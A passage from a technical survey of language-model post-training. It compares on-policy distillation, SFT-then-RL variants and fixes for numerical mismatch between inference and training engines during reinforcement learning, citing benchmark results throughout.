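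Thinking Machines started from the 60% checkpoint and compared two ways of reaching 70%. They also quote the Qwen3 technical report's comparison with RL, which started from a model at 55.0%.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 2 million prompts | About 70% (extrapolated) | 4.9 × 10²¹ operations |
| On-policy distillation, about 150 steps | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations |
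| RL (Qwen3 report) | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| On-policy distillation (Qwen3 report) | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about 30, or 9 if the teacher's answers already exist. Nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, so both factors assume that the slowing trend would continue without stalling.

In another test, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model in fewer than 10 steps. A student can copy a policy quickly once RL has found it, but on-policy distillation can't replace RL's search for the policy when there is no better teacher.

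An earlier version of the same model can also serve as the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data cut its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, and distillation from the earlier version then raised it to 83%.

### When the teacher's grades stop helping

In one example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives low probability to the phrases that begin this wrong approach, but not to the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable from the text before it. The grades therefore mainly penalize the start of an error rather than its consequences.

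The student's prefixes are off-policy for the teacher. *O²PD* (2026) measured the effect on MATH-500 with a student that scored 73.8% on its own and a teacher that scored 85.8%. Longer prefixes from the teacher raised the student's score, and longer prefixes from the student lowered the teacher's. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's accuracy fell markedly the later it took over a wrong student answer.

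According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), after the student makes a mistake, the teacher's probability is split between continuing consistently with the mistake and backtracking. If the student has fallen into a loop of repeated phrases, the teacher tends to predict more repetition, and the training signal disappears. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a capable student only on problems it was failing. During training, the KL divergence from the teacher fell, but so did accuracy on held-out problems. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that on-policy distillation is working.

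The broadest test is *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which compared training on fresh student answers with training on a fixed set that the student had written before training began. The teacher graded both in the same way. The fixed set did better in 14 of 17 pairs of student and teacher. The result depended on the overlap between the two models, measured as the share of their 64 most likely tokens that they had in common at each position of the initial student's answers. In the nine pairs with an overlap below 64%, the fixed set led by 1.5 to 7.6 points, averaged over training. In the eight with 69% or more, the difference was between −1.4 and +1.4 points.

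They attribute this to fresh answers from a poorly matched student growing longer during training and moving further from anything the teacher would write. Allowing longer answers did hurt a low-overlap pair and help a high-overlap one. The longer limit also inflates their headline gain of 13.6 points, because fresh answers in that comparison could run to 16,000 tokens. When both methods were limited to 4,000 tokens, the gain for the same pair was 9.5 points at the last step.

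The fixed set still had to come from the student, since the teacher's answers gave worse results in the same test. The answers in the set also had to be reasonably good. When the student was a base model, fresh answers gave better results than the fixed set.

Other remedies change the trajectory. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists cutting answers short, having the teacher rewrite them, and having the teacher and student take turns writing. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the whole answer when the student succeeds and only its opening when the student fails. But when Zhao and colleagues trained on only the first quarter of each answer, with more answers to keep the number of tokens equal, the student learned more slowly and performed worse at the end.

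### SFT as preparation for RL

Many pipelines run SFT and then RL, and picking the SFT checkpoint with the highest score can lead to a worse model after RL. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 19 models with different losses, then gave them all the same RL training on logic puzzles. The ranking changed substantially. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model with the best SFT score had been trained with a loss that counts only tokens to which the model already gives a high enough probability, and it was the worst of all after RL.

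They blame continuations that the student will not follow. Suppose the teacher writes A, then B with probability 0.9, then C with probability 0.8, while the student would follow A with B and C at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. SFT teaches the student to write A as a step towards B and C. In RL the student writes A and then goes somewhere else, so the lesson is of little use. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the SFT loss of each token by the importance ratio of everything after it:

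$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})}$$

Without the discount $\gamma$, A gets a weight of (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.03. In practice, PEAR clips each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35, so a weight is low only when the two models disagree over many tokens. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a token 1,000 positions before the end keeps only 37% of its weight even when the models agree completely.

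After identical RL, models trained with PEAR had higher average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks than models trained with ordinary SFT. The averages were 43% versus 39% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 41% versus 35% for the 8B model, and 39% versus 14% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. With ordinary SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 1% on AIME 2024 after RL, so much of its gain probably came from avoiding damage that ordinary SFT caused. Weighting each token by its own ratio, without regard to what follows, did worse than ordinary SFT at three of four model sizes.

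PEAR requires the teacher's probabilities, which are unavailable when the teacher is a closed model or a person. Zhang and colleagues used probabilities from Qwen3-32B instead of those from the model that had written the data, and matched the original result on single attempts.

SFT before RL is still useful. In a test on a different set of puzzles, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 15.0% with RL alone, 53.3% with ordinary SFT followed by RL, and 61.7% with PEAR followed by RL.

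### Starting from the opening of a correct solution

SFT on a small set of answers can also make a model too certain. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that it sharply reduced entropy, which then fell to as little as 0.01 during RL. The chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts began to drop after about 100 RL steps. Putting the same answers into RL with importance weights produced noisy gradients and eventually a spike. Their alternative, PrefixRL, never trains on the old text and uses it only as part of the prompt:

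1. Collect hard problems. The main experiment used 1,000 on which Llama 3.1 8B, after distillation on long reasoning answers, had failed in all of 512 attempts.
2. Sample from the starting model until it produces one correct answer to each problem. At a success rate of $p$, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average.
3. Cut each correct answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and append each opening to its problem. The training set then holds 3,000 problems with an opening and the 1,000 originals without one.
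4. Run on-policy RL on all 4,000. The model finishes each solution, the usual checker scores the result, and the gradient covers only the tokens that the model has just written.

The loss contains no off-policy tokens, so it needs no importance ratio. The openings raise the success rate from almost zero to a level where some answers in a group succeed and others fail. For several problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the opening included the decisive idea, and then it jumped.

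Setlur and colleagues prove that starting from the openings of correct answers does not change what counts as the best policy, provided that some policy of the same model class could reproduce those answers. A policy that solves every original problem by reproducing them can also finish every opening, so the same policy can be optimal for both goals.

PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as SFT followed by RL, even counting the compute for step 2. Final accuracy on the original problems, without openings, was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 higher for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy without openings rose even when every training problem had one, though more slowly when all the openings were long. The model did more than copy the openings. On one problem, nearly 90% of its early answers used a theorem that most of the openings mentioned. That share declined during training,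 while an approach that had appeared in fewer than 2% of answers became more common. Openings from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

The SFT baseline was trained on only one answer per problem, about 1,000 in all. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger set would eventually fix the loss of entropy but would take more resources up front. The speed-up applies to very hard problems for which correct solutions are scarce.

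### Mixing, rewriting and retrying

CHORD, the method that Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, trains on the expert's text but limits its influence. It combines two losses:

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

In one version, $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. In the other, $\mu$ stays fixed, for example at 0.1, and each expert token's loss is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that token. This weight is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at both $p=0.01$ and $p=0.99$. The small weights help prevent tokens that the model would hardly ever write from disrupting it, and tokens that it already knows from making it overconfident. However, the model also learns slowly from unfamiliar tokens, which may carry the new knowledge.

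With the token weights, CHORD scored 62.5% on AMC problems, compared with 58.4% for RL started from the best SFT checkpoint and 52.1% for RL alone. On AIME 2024, CHORD scored 18.2% and SFT followed by RL scored 17.1%, a difference of about a third of one problem. CHORD's answers averaged 2,444 tokens, about half the length of those from SFT followed by RL. Training with a constant $\mu$ and no token weights could do worse than RL alone.

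Another approach changes the data before training. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from the model for each of about 48,000 problems and kept a correct one if there was any. If there was none, they showed the model the expert's solution and asked it to solve the problem in its own way. If that also failed, they used the expert's text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model produced 28,752 of the answers unaided and 11,620 after seeing the expert's solution, and the remaining 7,634 were the expert's.

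Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 21.7% before training, 23.2% after SFT on the expert's text and 30.3% after SFT on the rewritten set. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the expert's text lowered accuracy from 15.4% to 11.4%, while the rewritten set raised it to 19.1%. Most of the alignment came from problems that the model could already solve. On those problems, the average log-probability of a Qwen answer rose from −184 to −83, compared with a rise from −281 to −259 on problems the model solved with help. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) likewise combines a modified loss with a data step that realigns the answers with the model's distribution. The resulting models generalised as well as those trained with offline preference methods such as DPO.

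*Reflect-then-Retry Reinforcement Learning*, or R³L (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), creates new successes from the model's failures. Half of each group of eight trajectories consists of ordinary attempts. The model then diagnoses each attempt using feedback such as error messages, identifies the turn where it went wrong, and tries again from there with the diagnosis in its prompt. The training data joins the original opening to the new ending and leaves out the diagnosis, so the model learns to act correctly without the hint. This makes the ending off-policy, because the model wrote it with the diagnosis in its prompt.

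R³L drops the importance ratio because it is unreliable here, applies no gradient to the shared opening, and multiplies positive advantages by 3 so that failures do not dominate. The environment or checker scores every retry, and only retries that beat the first attempt are used for additional SFT on diagnosing and retrying. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 72.1% with R³L, 56.2% with R³L without the retries, and 47.4% with GRPO. Another method that learns from written criticism scored higher, at 79.8%, but R³L led on the other eight benchmarks for that model. Success depends on whether the model can use its own diagnosis. On household tasks, retries improved on 73.9% of first attempts with the 7B Qwen model, but on only 12.8% with a 3B Llama model.

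### The case for filtered teacher answers

Ordinary SFT on another model's correct answers remains a stable method, and some of the evidence against it came from faulty software. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced weak SFT baselines in several papers to two bugs. One, in the DeepSpeed training library, passed only the first part of each batch's gradient to the optimiser. The other gave short and long batches equal weight in the loss. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. Another SFT baseline scored lower by a similar amount because its learning rate was too low and other settings were poor.

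They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 answers, which earlier researchers had filtered to remove wrong and overlong ones. The model averaged 52.2% on six mathematics benchmarks after SFT alone and 57.0% after SFT followed by RL. Among five methods that mix expert data into RL, the best reported average was 53.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on less mathematics, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixing method. A mixing method scored higher only on questions outside mathematics, where one reached 62.5%, compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by RL.

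CHORD was not among the five. It starts with a model that already has an established style and uses 5,000 expert answers, whereas Limozin and colleagues started with base models and used nine times as much data. Both results fit the curve of disruption and recovery described above, in which accuracy falls after training on a small amount of text the model didn't write and recovers with a large amount. Several of the rival methods also start by training on such text. Thinking Machines ran SFT on 400,000 prompts before on-policy distillation, and PrefixRL's Llama model learned to reason at length from another model's answers.

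### Matching the source to the situation

If the model already solves some of the problems, training on its own fresh answers with a reward is enough. If it fails on all of them but a few correct solutions exist, having the model continue from the openings of those solutions is safer than using them for SFT. If the environment returns informative errors and the model is strong enough to act on them, retries can produce successful trajectories that nobody has written down.

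A base model that lacks the format or the knowledge needs SFT on a large set of correct answers from a stronger model, followed by RL. A short RL run from each candidate checkpoint is a better way to choose between them than comparing their SFT scores. Plain SFT on a few thousand expert answers can make a model that has already had post-training worse, so it is worth rewriting the answers or limiting their weight. The same applies to human solutions, which are best kept for problems that no available model can solve.

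On-policy distillation suits a student whose teacher exposes its probabilities and writes similarly. Measuring their token overlap on a sample of the student's answers takes little time. If the overlap is below about 64%, it is probably better to train on a fixed set of the student's initial answers than on fresh ones.

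## Making the sampler and the trainer agree

Even when a model trains on its own fresh answers, the sampler and the trainer usually assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Because of this *training-inference mismatch*, the drift described earlier can begin at the first update.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

The sampler usually runs on an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, and the trainer on a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. The inference engine generates one token at a time and stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens. The training engine already has the whole answer and processes all its tokens in parallel. Each engine also has its own *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. The two engines implement the same formulas but do the arithmetic in different orders.

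The order of addition matters because computers round the results. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.003 again gives the same result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. These differences carry through the layers to the token probabilities.

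Wang (2026), in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, lists batch size, number of GPUs and GPU type as factors that change the result. An engine divides its calculations into blocks that suit the current batch, so a prompt's probabilities can depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Inference engines often split each matrix across several GPUs and add the partial results, whereas FSDP divides the model by layer. Some mismatches don't come from rounding. For example, one version of vLLM could not, for a time, return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from.

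*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the effect in one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. After "The problem states", vLLM's most likely next token was "that". The trainer, using the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. The two engines nearly agreed on most of the other tokens.

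Unlikely tokens suffer most. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the importance ratio of a token as

$$\frac{p}{q}=1+(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability, $q$ is the sampler's, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their log-odds. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with $p=0.1$ but only 1.006 for one with $p=0.99$. Measurements on about 12 million tokens showed that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ changed by less than a factor of two between likely and unlikely tokens, while the typical deviation of the ratio changed by a factor of about 300,000.

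*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) argues that errors on unlikely tokens have the systematic bias needed for drift, and that this bias accumulates over long answers. Yu and colleagues found a median $\varepsilon$ within 0.006 of zero at every level of probability, which suggests that any bias is small for typical tokens. But a median is little guide to the extreme cases, which have the largest ratios.

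Extreme cases are much more common in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. Yu and colleagues compared the two engines at 6,000 positions for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and an ordinary *dense* model, Qwen1.5-14B, which uses all its weights for every token. They measured the difference between the engines' log-probabilities for each likely next token:

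| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share of differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The engines chose different sets of experts in 3.69 of the 24 layers on average, and they chose the same sets in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Even at those positions, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times that of the dense model. Different expert choices earlier in the prefix may explain part of this remaining variation, but the measurements could not isolate their effect.

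### Four failed runs at ByteDance

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance described four GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step used 1,024 trajectories, 16 for each of 64 prompts. Some runs made one update per step and others made four. In every run, learning looked stable at first, then the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed.

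The usual fixes did not help. Even runs with one update per batch, which never reused data, failed, so Liu and colleagues began to suspect the engines rather than the algorithm.

A hardware comparison strengthened the suspicion. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025) summarises the group's measurements of per-token $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{sampler}\,\|\,\text{trainer})$ on three types of Nvidia GPU, which were between 0.0005 and 0.001 on the H20, between 0.001 and 0.01 on the L20, and between 0.01 and 1 on the A100. With the same code, training that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. This is strong evidence about the cause because the algorithm, data and weights stayed the same. However, it comes from only a few runs, and Liu and colleagues have since narrowed their claims to the runs that support them.

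Even on the H20, where training was stable, the values are more than a hundred times the earlier bound's limit of about $3\times10^{-6}$.

### An engine with no mismatch

The VeXact study provides the most direct test. VeXact is an inference engine that gives every sampled token a log-probability bit-for-bit identical to the FSDP trainer's. Both use the same model code and the same kernels, which group and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. VeXact doesn't speed up attention by splitting the stored results for earlier tokens into separately computed parts, as is common, because this would change the order of addition. It keeps other optimisations that don't change the arithmetic, so it is fast enough for real training runs.

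The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping, so that neither reused data nor clipping could hide the effect. One experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on competition mathematics with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM as the sampler, the model improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. The dense model Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact, so the problem does not depend on expert routing.

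### Recomputed and passed-through probabilities

A training program can either *recompute* the old probability in GRPO's ratio by running the old weights in the trainer, or *pass through* the probability that the sampler recorded. The VeXact study tried both with Qwen3-1.7B, using four updates per batch.

| Sampler and old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both are equal | Stayed around 0.93 |
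| vLLM, recomputed | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, passed through | Fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse to zero |

Runs with other random seeds, another mathematics data set and Llama 3.2 1B also favoured VeXact.

In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual KL estimates stayed flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Recomputation compares the trainer with its own earlier state, so the estimates exclude its distance from the sampler. For example, suppose the sampler gave a token probability 0.40, the trainer gave it 0.30, and an update then raised the trainer's value to 0.303. The recomputed ratio is 0.303/0.30, or 1.01, while the passed-through ratio is 0.303/0.40, or 0.76. A common KL estimate, $r-1-\log r$ for a ratio $r$, is 0.00005 in the first case and 0.035 in the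 second.

The recomputed ratio also distorted the loss. The study split tokens by the sign of their advantage and measured how far the ratio shifted each token's contribution from its value at a ratio of 1. With VeXact, the contributions were the same whether the denominator came from the trainer or the sampler. With vLLM, the contributions based on the trainer's probabilities shifted differently for positive and negative advantages, and the shift was larger for negative ones. The mismatch therefore added systematic error to the update as well as noise.

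Passing the sampler's probabilities through gives the right denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's arithmetic. An update can exploit numerical quirks found only in the trainer, so the apparent improvement doesn't carry over to the sampler's answers. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K for ten steps and remeasured the log-probabilities of past answers after the updates. The log-probability moved against the sign of the advantage for 17.3% of tokens, compared with none when using VeXact.

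The absence of any wrong moves is surprising, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one can easily push another in the wrong direction. Ten steps on school mathematics can't show that these wrong moves caused the later decline. The comparison still supports the claim that the trainer's gradient can point in a poor direction for the sampler even when the ratio has the right denominator.

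### Which corrections come close

The study then compared VeXact with methods that change the loss but not the engines. Each method discarded an entire answer if its total mismatch exceeded a threshold. Two also weighted each remaining token by the *correction ratio*, the trainer's old probability divided by the sampler's, capped at 2.

Discarding answers according to the correction ratio gave higher rewards than discarding them according to the passed-through ratio, which is the current trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The passed-through ratio mixes the mismatch with the change that training is supposed to produce. In the example above, the correction ratio of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, times the recomputed ratio of 1.01 gives a passed-through ratio of 0.76. Adding the token weights brought the reward closest to that of VeXact. The choice between two formulas for the total mismatch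 made little difference.

A well-chosen correction can therefore nearly match an exact engine, at least for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The thresholds came from earlier work, and without an exact run for comparison, a team can't tell how much loss remains when it uses them.

### Changing the engines

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to fix the mismatch in the engines instead of correcting for it in the loss. Computing the correction ratio usually requires another forward pass through the trainer, which takes about a quarter of the training compute. The correction also optimises the weights for the trainer's arithmetic, but users will get their answers from an inference engine.

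| Change | Part of the mismatch it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching batch-invariant kernels | All of it | Slower generation and new kernels in both engines |
| FP16 in place of BF16 | Most rounding differences | A narrower range of numbers, which requires loss scaling |
| A 32-bit output layer | Rounding in the final layer | Slightly more compute |
| Replay of expert routing | Different choices of experts | Storage, and possibly a biased update |

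### Batch-invariant kernels

A *batch-invariant* kernel processes each item in a batch separately and adds its numbers in a fixed order, so the other items don't affect the result. Wang also describes tree-based kernels, which add partial results in the same binary-tree order no matter how many GPUs share the work.

An inference engine can return the same probability every time and still differ from the trainer. To make the two agree exactly, developers have to check every kernel in the forward pass, bring the inference engine's versions into the trainer, and write the matching gradient calculations. Lu reports that a project that did this for vLLM got faster learning and higher final rewards but ran about 2.4 times slower.

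That slowdown is hard to accept for a large run, but a short comparison with an exact engine can show whether mismatch is causing a collapse. The slowdown may also shrink. The VeXact study notes that DeepSeek-V4 uses optimised kernels to reduce the slowdown from adding numbers in a fixed order.

### FP16 and the output layer

Qi and colleagues propose a much cheaper change. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but they divide them differently between range and precision:

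| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exponent (range) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for the fraction (precision) | 7 | 10 |
| Next value above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest value | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 66,000 |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16. In the earlier example, adding 0.003 twice to 1 gives 1.0059 in FP16, whichever addition comes first. But FP16 rounds very small gradients to zero. *Loss scaling* prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients and dividing the gradients by the same number before the update. For example, FP16 would round a gradient of $10^{-8}$ to zero, but multiplying it by 65,536 gives about 0.00066, which FP16 can represent. Standard training software adjusts the multiplier automatically, although all the GPUs must first check together that no value has become too large.

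BF16's wide range helps in pre-training, but it matters less in RL because the magnitudes of the model's weights and activations have largely settled by then. Qi and colleagues compared the formats across several loss functions, dense and mixture-of-experts models, and two training frameworks, and found that FP16 made training faster and more stable. Higher precision alone did not improve the answers. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. The benefit in training therefore seems to come from closer agreement between the sampling and training engines.

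Other groups saw smaller benefits. When Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, FP16 raised the average score on five benchmarks by less than 0.3 points over BF16 without a correction. More precise arithmetic makes a swap of experts less likely but can't rule it out. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 run had, even though the model was dense. FP16 is still an easy first change to try when the software supports it.

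A still simpler option is to use 32 bits only for the output layer, which turns the model's last internal state into token scores. This has not prevented collapse in the tests that Qi and colleagues cite, and Lu describes the improvement as slight. That layer's input still contains rounding differences from all the earlier layers. Wang describes a more thorough method, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It is as stable as full 32-bit inference and needs less memory, but generation takes about twice as long as in BF16.

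### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced *Rollout Routing Replay* (R3). The sampler records which experts it used for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same ones.

Suppose the sampler chose experts 2 and 7, but the trainer's router scores expert 2 at 1.5, expert 5 at 1.001 and expert 7 at 1.000. Without replay, the trainer would use experts 2 and 5. With replay, it uses 2 and 7, and a softmax over its own scores for those two gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Because the weights come from the trainer's scores, the gradient can still train the router.

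Of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) ranks replay as the most important for stable RL. But the records take up a lot of space. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes an open-source training system, they contain one 32-bit integer for each token, layer and selected expert. A 20,000-token answer from a model with 48 layers and 8 experts per token therefore needs about 31 megabytes, and a batch of 512 such answers needs about 16 gigabytes. In multi-turn tasks, the software must also match the records to the right tokens across the whole episode. *T1* (2026) adds a rule for handling missing or unusable records.

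Replay can also bias the update, because the trainer learns with experts that its own router might not have selected. The Qwen team's *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) compares R3 with an older method that replays the experts chosen by the trainer under the old weights. The older method has no effect on the first update on a batch, because the weights haven't changed yet, and it limits the effect of later changes in routing. Unlike R3, it doesn't reduce the mismatch between the engines.

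The KAT-Coder team, whose work Lu summarises, found that a mixture-of-experts model can give noticeably different probabilities each time the same inference engine processes the same text. They had that engine compute the old probabilities eight times and used the average. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, training crashed after 60 to 80 steps with either recomputed or passed-through probabilities, but continued to improve with the average. Averaging avoids the extra pass through the trainer and storing routing records, but it reduces only the random part of the error.

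### Cheaper arithmetic for generation

Some teams accept a larger mismatch to save time. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation can take up to 70% of the time of a training step. *Quantisation* speeds up generation by storing numbers in fewer bits, and so less precisely. In the common 8-bit format FP8, the next value above 1 is 1.125. Using FP8 for the sampler halves the memory for its weights and, in the paper's tests with Qwen3-8B, made generation 1.13 to 1.28 times as fast.

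The loss of accuracy was largest on hard problems. After RL with an FP8 sampler and a BF16 trainer, Qwen3-8B scored 87.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% when both used BF16. On AIME 2025 it scored 26.8%, compared with 36.7%. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* found that capped importance weights could preserve performance with 8-bit sampling. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, such weights raised the AIME 2025 score to 34.2%, recovering most of the loss.

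They argue that quantisation noise helps early in training, when it broadens exploration by making the sampler try answers that the trainer would seldom write. Later, as the policy becomes more certain, the noise mainly distorts the gradient. In a run with LLaDA-8B, a model that refines its whole answer over several passes, the effective share of samples after importance weighting fell from above 95% to below 70%. Their method therefore adjusts the strength of each batch's correction according to the measured mismatch and the reliability of the batch's weights. Models trained this way with FP8 sampling scored at least as high as those trained entirely in BF16 in eight of twelve comparisons, and less than one point lower in the other four.

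The growing mismatch and the lower final scores are good evidence of the later harm. The evidence for useful exploration is weaker, consisting of the early reward curve and a few scores above the BF16 result, such as 43.3% on AIME 2025, a lead of about two problems out of 30. Zhou and colleagues leave a precise account of the exploration effect to future work. Until someone compares FP8 noise with an equal amount of deliberate randomness in a BF16 sampler, speed remains the better reason to use FP8.

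Another solution is to use the same low precision in both engines, though this makes the trainer's arithmetic less precise. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch between FP8 sampling and BF16 training grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model, and that using FP8 for both eliminates the part caused by quantisation.

At 4 bits, using the same format for training and sampling has not been enough to prevent a drop in accuracy. In *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B trained on GSM8K reached 82.0% accuracy when both training and sampling used a 4-bit format. With 4-bit training and BF16 sampling, it reached 86.9%, close to the result with BF16 throughout. Most of the drop therefore came from the sampler, particularly from rounding its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token.

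When a format has so few possible values, two engines that both use it can still round nearly equal numbers to different values. One common 4-bit format has no values between 2 and 3, so an engine that computes 2.49 stores 2 and one that computes 2.51 stores 3. *TRACE* (2026) addresses this for mixture-of-experts models by using the sampler's rounding results to guide the trainer's rounding.

Like quantisation, sparse attention makes sampling faster. It lets each new token use only part of the earlier text. Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Efficient LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that this produced a KL divergence between sampler and trainer almost a hundred times as large as that from using slightly old weights. Answers became shorter and training could collapse, even with importance weights. To fix this, they trained a small add-on to the sampler by on-policy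 distillation, with the full-attention model as the teacher. This restored the accuracy of ordinary training and made the pipeline 1.72 times as fast with 16,000-token answers.

### Can a lower learning rate solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the mismatch comes mainly from number formats. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Of the importance-weight corrections they tried, only capped token weights prevented a collapse. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low with no change to the engines.

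They observed that the gradient norm rose late in training, although the useful signal should have been shrinking as the model learned the problems. They conclude that noise increasingly dominated the gradient. For a smooth objective, halving the learning rate roughly halves the progress from each step but reduces the penalty from noise by three quarters. They also suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small rounding differences have larger effects, which would make the mismatch grow.

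A low learning rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so the schedule times the decay from a warning sign, a surge in answer length. The average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, at around step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B model. Longer answers give small errors more room to accumulate. The schedule multiplies the step number of the surge by about 1.8 and halves the learning rate at intervals of that length, down to a tenth of its initial value. For the 4B model, the interval was 204 steps, and the learning rate fell from $10^{-6}$ to the minimum of $10^{-7}$ after 816 steps.

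This stabilised both models and rescued the FP16 run. An interval of 250 steps only delayed the 4B model's collapse, and the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 declined with an interval of 204 steps, so the timing matters. The factor of 1.8 comes from the same two runs that the schedule was meant to fix.

A lower learning rate also slows drift towards the sampler, so its success does not rule out mismatch as the cause. The collapse in FP16 doesn't settle the question either, because FP16 leaves some mismatch. The VeXact runs are a better test because they used exact probabilities and remained stable. If optimisation alone were at fault, they should have failed as the vLLM runs did. Both sets of experiments fit the explanation that the engines introduce the initial error and large updates amplify it. A learning-rate schedule is then a reasonable safeguard for teams that can't change their engines,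 although it slows learning and doesn't remove the error.

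## Deciding how old the samples may be

A sampler with outdated weights produces off-policy text even if its arithmetic exactly matches the trainer's. Teams doing large runs accept some staleness because waiting for fresh samples leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Why large runs generate and train at the same time

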